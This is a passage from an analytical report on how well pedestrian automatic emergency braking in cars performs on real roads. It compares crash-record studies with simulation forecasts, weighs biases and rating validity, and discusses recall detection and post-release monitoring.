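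Newer US data also do not show that darkness makes much difference. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 7,447 crashes that injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a device such as a scooter, 804 of them in unlit darkness. Applying the simple calculation to its figures gives reductions of 25% in daylight, 33% in lit darkness and 29% in unlit darkness. These figures overstate the benefit because they lack the adjustments that reduced 26% to 9%. The comparison between lighting conditions is more informative, and PARTS found no statistically significant difference. This is compatible with the poor results of night tests on the track, because drivers also see less at night, so a system that works less often may have more crashes left to prevent.

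PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the most precise estimates by severity:

| Worst injury in the crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval | Crashes with and without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury or death | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% | 4,173 and 13,047 |
| Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3% | 3,077 and 9,557 |
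| Serious injury or death | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% | 1,268 and 4,223 |

PARTS had too few deaths to analyse separately. Its figures also include cyclists, whom many early systems could not detect. If cyclists made up a third of the cases and the systems did nothing for them, an overall reduction of 8.5% would mean a reduction of about 13% for pedestrians. That would account for part of the difference from Cicchino's 27%. The rest may come from the choice of models, the adjustments and chance.

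In the 2026 analysis, cars with pedestrian AEB unexpectedly accounted for a larger share of the crashes involving people aged 15 to 19 (29%) than of those involving adults aged 20 to 64 (24%). Teenagers may step out more suddenly, or they may walk in places with newer cars. The control crashes cannot rule out the second explanation because they involve no pedestrians. For children aged 4 to 9, the share was only 21%. These crashes give no sign that production systems protect children less than adults, although detectors missed children more often in photograph tests.

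### Biases in the comparison

People who pay for optional safety equipment may drive more carefully than those who don't, which would make the equipment look more effective than it is. Adjusting for age and gender removes only part of this difference. Expensive versions of a car often have better headlights too, so Cicchino took headlights into account.

Some drivers switch the system off, which makes it appear less effective than it is, because the PARTS data record only whether a car left the factory with it. If one driver in ten switched it off, a true reduction of 20% would appear as 18%. A true reduction of 80% would appear as 20% only if three-quarters of drivers switched it off, which is implausible.

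Police reports miss many minor crashes, so PARTS left out pedestrian crashes without an injury. If a car brakes enough that the pedestrian it hits is not injured, the crash is excluded from the data and counts as prevented. A simulation that counts only avoided collisions would not include this benefit to the pedestrian.

The control crashes can also introduce an error, because a car that brakes suddenly is more likely to be hit from behind. If the system increased such crashes by 5%, an observed reduction of 8.5% in pedestrian crashes would correspond to a true reduction of about 4%. PARTS supports its choice of control crash with data on distances driven, so an error this large is unlikely.

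The data are also old by the time anyone can analyse them. PARTS's August 2026 report covers crashes only up to September 2023. A 2015 car could appear in nearly eight years of those records and a 2023 car in less than two, so older systems influence the result disproportionately.

### Why the forecasts were higher

Forecasts of deaths have no direct counterpart in these results, but some forecasts and outcomes both measure the share of pedestrian crashes that a system prevents:

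| Source | Type of evidence | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Leo and colleagues | Simulation, European crashes | 82% |
| Gruber | Simulation, Volvo's crash database | At least 66% |
| Gruber | Simulation, German crashes | 39.5% |
| Cicchino | Crash records, US | 25–27% |
| Amin and colleagues | Crash records, Sweden | 20% (10–30%) |

The comparison is still rough, because the countries and cars differ. But all the simulations lie above all the observed results.

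Weaknesses in the crash studies probably do not explain most of this gap. PARTS used the same kind of data and the same control crashes to estimate that automatic braking reduced collisions with a vehicle ahead by 49%, so the method can detect a large effect. Switching off automatic braking would presumably disable it for both vehicles and pedestrians, so drivers doing this cannot easily explain why it works so much better for vehicles.

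Old systems are part of the explanation, but perhaps not a large part. *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, from MITRE, which runs PARTS, reports that the reduction in collisions with vehicles ahead rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. For pedestrians, PARTS estimated a larger effect for cars from 2020 onwards than for earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). An improvement of a few percentage points would not bring the results close to 80%.

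Much of the gap probably comes from what the simulations left out, such as the obstructed views missing from the study by Leo and colleagues. Several moderate losses can together produce a low result. If the pedestrian comes into view in time in 80% of crashes, the software recognises the person in 70% of those, the system is confident enough to brake in 70% of the remainder, and braking then avoids the collision in 60%, the system prevents

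0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 24% of crashes.

These percentages are illustrative, but they show that no single part of the system has to perform terribly. Amin and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have tuned their systems too cautiously in order to avoid false braking. This fits Volvo's stated preference for late braking, but crash records can't confirm their explanation because they don't show what the software decided.

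Amin and colleagues also suspect that the system often does nothing. Among injured pedestrians reported by Swedish hospitals, 12.3% of those hit by cars with the system had serious injuries, compared with 11.9% of those hit by other cars. If the system had slowed many cars before impact, the injuries in the first group would probably have been milder. The researchers therefore propose that it prevents the collision in about a fifth of cases and takes no action in the rest.

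The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Only 17 people in the group with the system had serious injuries, and the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a reduction of a third in the risk. The system also changes the mix of crashes that still happen. For example, 50 slow crashes with a 4% risk of serious injury and 50 fast ones with a 20% risk have an average risk of 12%. If the system prevents 20 of the slow crashes and has no effect on the others, the average rises to 14%. An unchanged average could therefore mean that the system made some of the remaining crashes less severe.

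### Do cars with better scores hit fewer pedestrians?

Ratings encourage manufacturers to improve their scores, so it matters whether a better score also means fewer crashes. The closest evidence is about braking for other vehicles. PARTS linked crash records to results from NHTSA's rating programme for model years 2018 to 2023. In one of the tests, a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) approaches another travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h). Automatic braking prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in models that did not meet the test criteria than in the average model with the system.

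This suggests that track tests measure something useful. But models without a test result did better than average, which is hard to explain if the score is what matters. PARTS advises caution about that group, because results may be missing for several reasons. Failing models may also differ from the rest in weight or in who drives them.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forecasts for pedestrian AEB with crashes after release. Amin and colleagues cite studies in which cars with good Euro NCAP pedestrian scores injured people less severely, but those studies date from when the scores reflected how soft the front of the car was. Although they show that one kind of pedestrian test can predict injuries, they don't show that a braking test can predict crashes.

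Some indirect evidence suggests that cars that do better in tests also have fewer pedestrian crashes after release. *The Pedestrian Problem* (Aylor, 2022) reports that pedestrian-related insurance claims fell by 35% for Subarus with the EyeSight system, a larger reduction than in any of the broader studies. A Subaru was also by far the best of the three cars in the IIHS clothing tests. However, this evidence comes from only one make, the two studies did not cover the same cars, and insurance claims differ from police-reported crashes.

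At night, too, track and crash results agreed at first. After Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads, IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness. Most of those with cameras scored one grade lower than in daylight with high beams and two grades lower with low beams. The one SUV that relied only on radar did equally well by day and by night, but was the worst of the eight in daylight. The later crash data weaken this agreement because they show no clear difference in benefit between lit and unlit roads.

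Test scores have also improved much faster than measured performance on the road. Aylor's slides show that the share of vehicles with the top IIHS pedestrian rating rose from 21% in 2019 to 54% in 2022. If the rating predicts crashes well, newer cars should do noticeably better. PARTS's estimates are higher for newer cars, but the data are compatible with no improvement.

A direct study looks feasible. If the best-scoring cars prevented 15% of pedestrian crashes and the worst-scoring 5%, researchers would need about 1,300 crashes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they adjusted for drivers and models. PARTS already has data on over 4,000 crashes involving cars with the system. NHTSA's programme had no pedestrian braking test in those years, but IIHS has published ratings since 2019, and PARTS could group models by rating without identifying manufacturers.

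Until someone does this, a better score is good evidence that a car brakes better in the tested situations. Such a car will probably also hit fewer people, since a car that fails to stop for a dummy in daylight is unlikely to do better on a busy street. But there is no basis for converting a difference of, for example, two rating points into a number of crashes. Amin and colleagues conclude that current tests do not seem valid for real traffic, but their data cannot establish this because they did not compare cars with different scores.

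### Volvo's recall of 2020

In March 2020, Volvo recalled more than 700,000 cars worldwide because their automatic emergency braking might fail to respond. The Danish motoring club FDM had exposed the fault when an XC60 it was testing did not brake as it should have.

Crash statistics would have taken far longer to reveal such a problem. If 700,000 cars each drive 13,000 km a year, they cover 9.1 billion km and, at the US rate of one pedestrian hit per 70 million km, would hit about 130 people a year without automatic braking. A system that prevented 20% of these collisions would reduce the number to 104, so a fault that disabled it in every car would have added 26 a year, spread over many countries. To detect the increase, someone would have had to combine those countries' records and rule out other causes.

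A few track runs are enough to find a fault that stops a car from braking at all. But a laboratory has to test cars that customers can buy, and repeat the test when the manufacturer changes the software or parts, because a rating for an earlier version doesn't show that a later one works. Repeat tests are much less useful for finding a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

### What monitoring can detect, and when

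Releasing software to 10,000 cars first can reveal frequent false braking in about a week. But those cars would hit only about two people in a year, which is too few to show whether the software protects pedestrians. Even with a million cars, it would take a long time to find out.

The fairest comparison would choose at random which cars receive the software first. The drivers and models in the two groups would then be alike on average, so optional equipment and model year could not distort the result. The table assumes a million cars divided equally between the two groups, each driven 13,000 km a year, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

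| True reduction in pedestrians hit | Pedestrians hit by the group without the software | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 6 months |
| 20% | 355 | 3.8 years |
| 9% | 1,852 | 20 years |

No manufacturer could justify withholding a useful safety function from half of its customers for four years. A delay of a few weeks would be easier to defend, and would allow a fair comparison of false braking and of how often drivers switch the system off. Manufacturers have to pool their data, as they do in PARTS, to measure the effect on collisions. Even with pooled data, MITRE describes the January 2025 estimate as the partnership's first statistically significant result for pedestrian AEB, seven years after the partnership began.

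Individual crashes can provide useful information much sooner than crash rates can. At the US rate, a million cars without working pedestrian AEB would hit someone about every two days. If each car saved its camera images and the software's decisions, engineers could see whether the system had failed to detect the pedestrian, detected them too late, or detected them but not triggered the brakes. Ten crashes in which it failed to detect someone in reflective clothing would justify an investigation, even though ten is far too few to estimate a rate. Petersson and colleagues used images from 33 Volvo cars, which shows that this kind of recording is possible.

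Engineers could learn even more from occasions when the driver braked hard for a pedestrian and avoided a collision. These are much more common than crashes, and the recordings would show whether the software had recognised the person by the time the driver reacted. The recordings could not show whether the car would have stopped by itself, because the driver acted before the system had to. But if recognition became less reliable after a software update, the manufacturer could find out within weeks and withdraw the update before the change appeared in any crash statistics.
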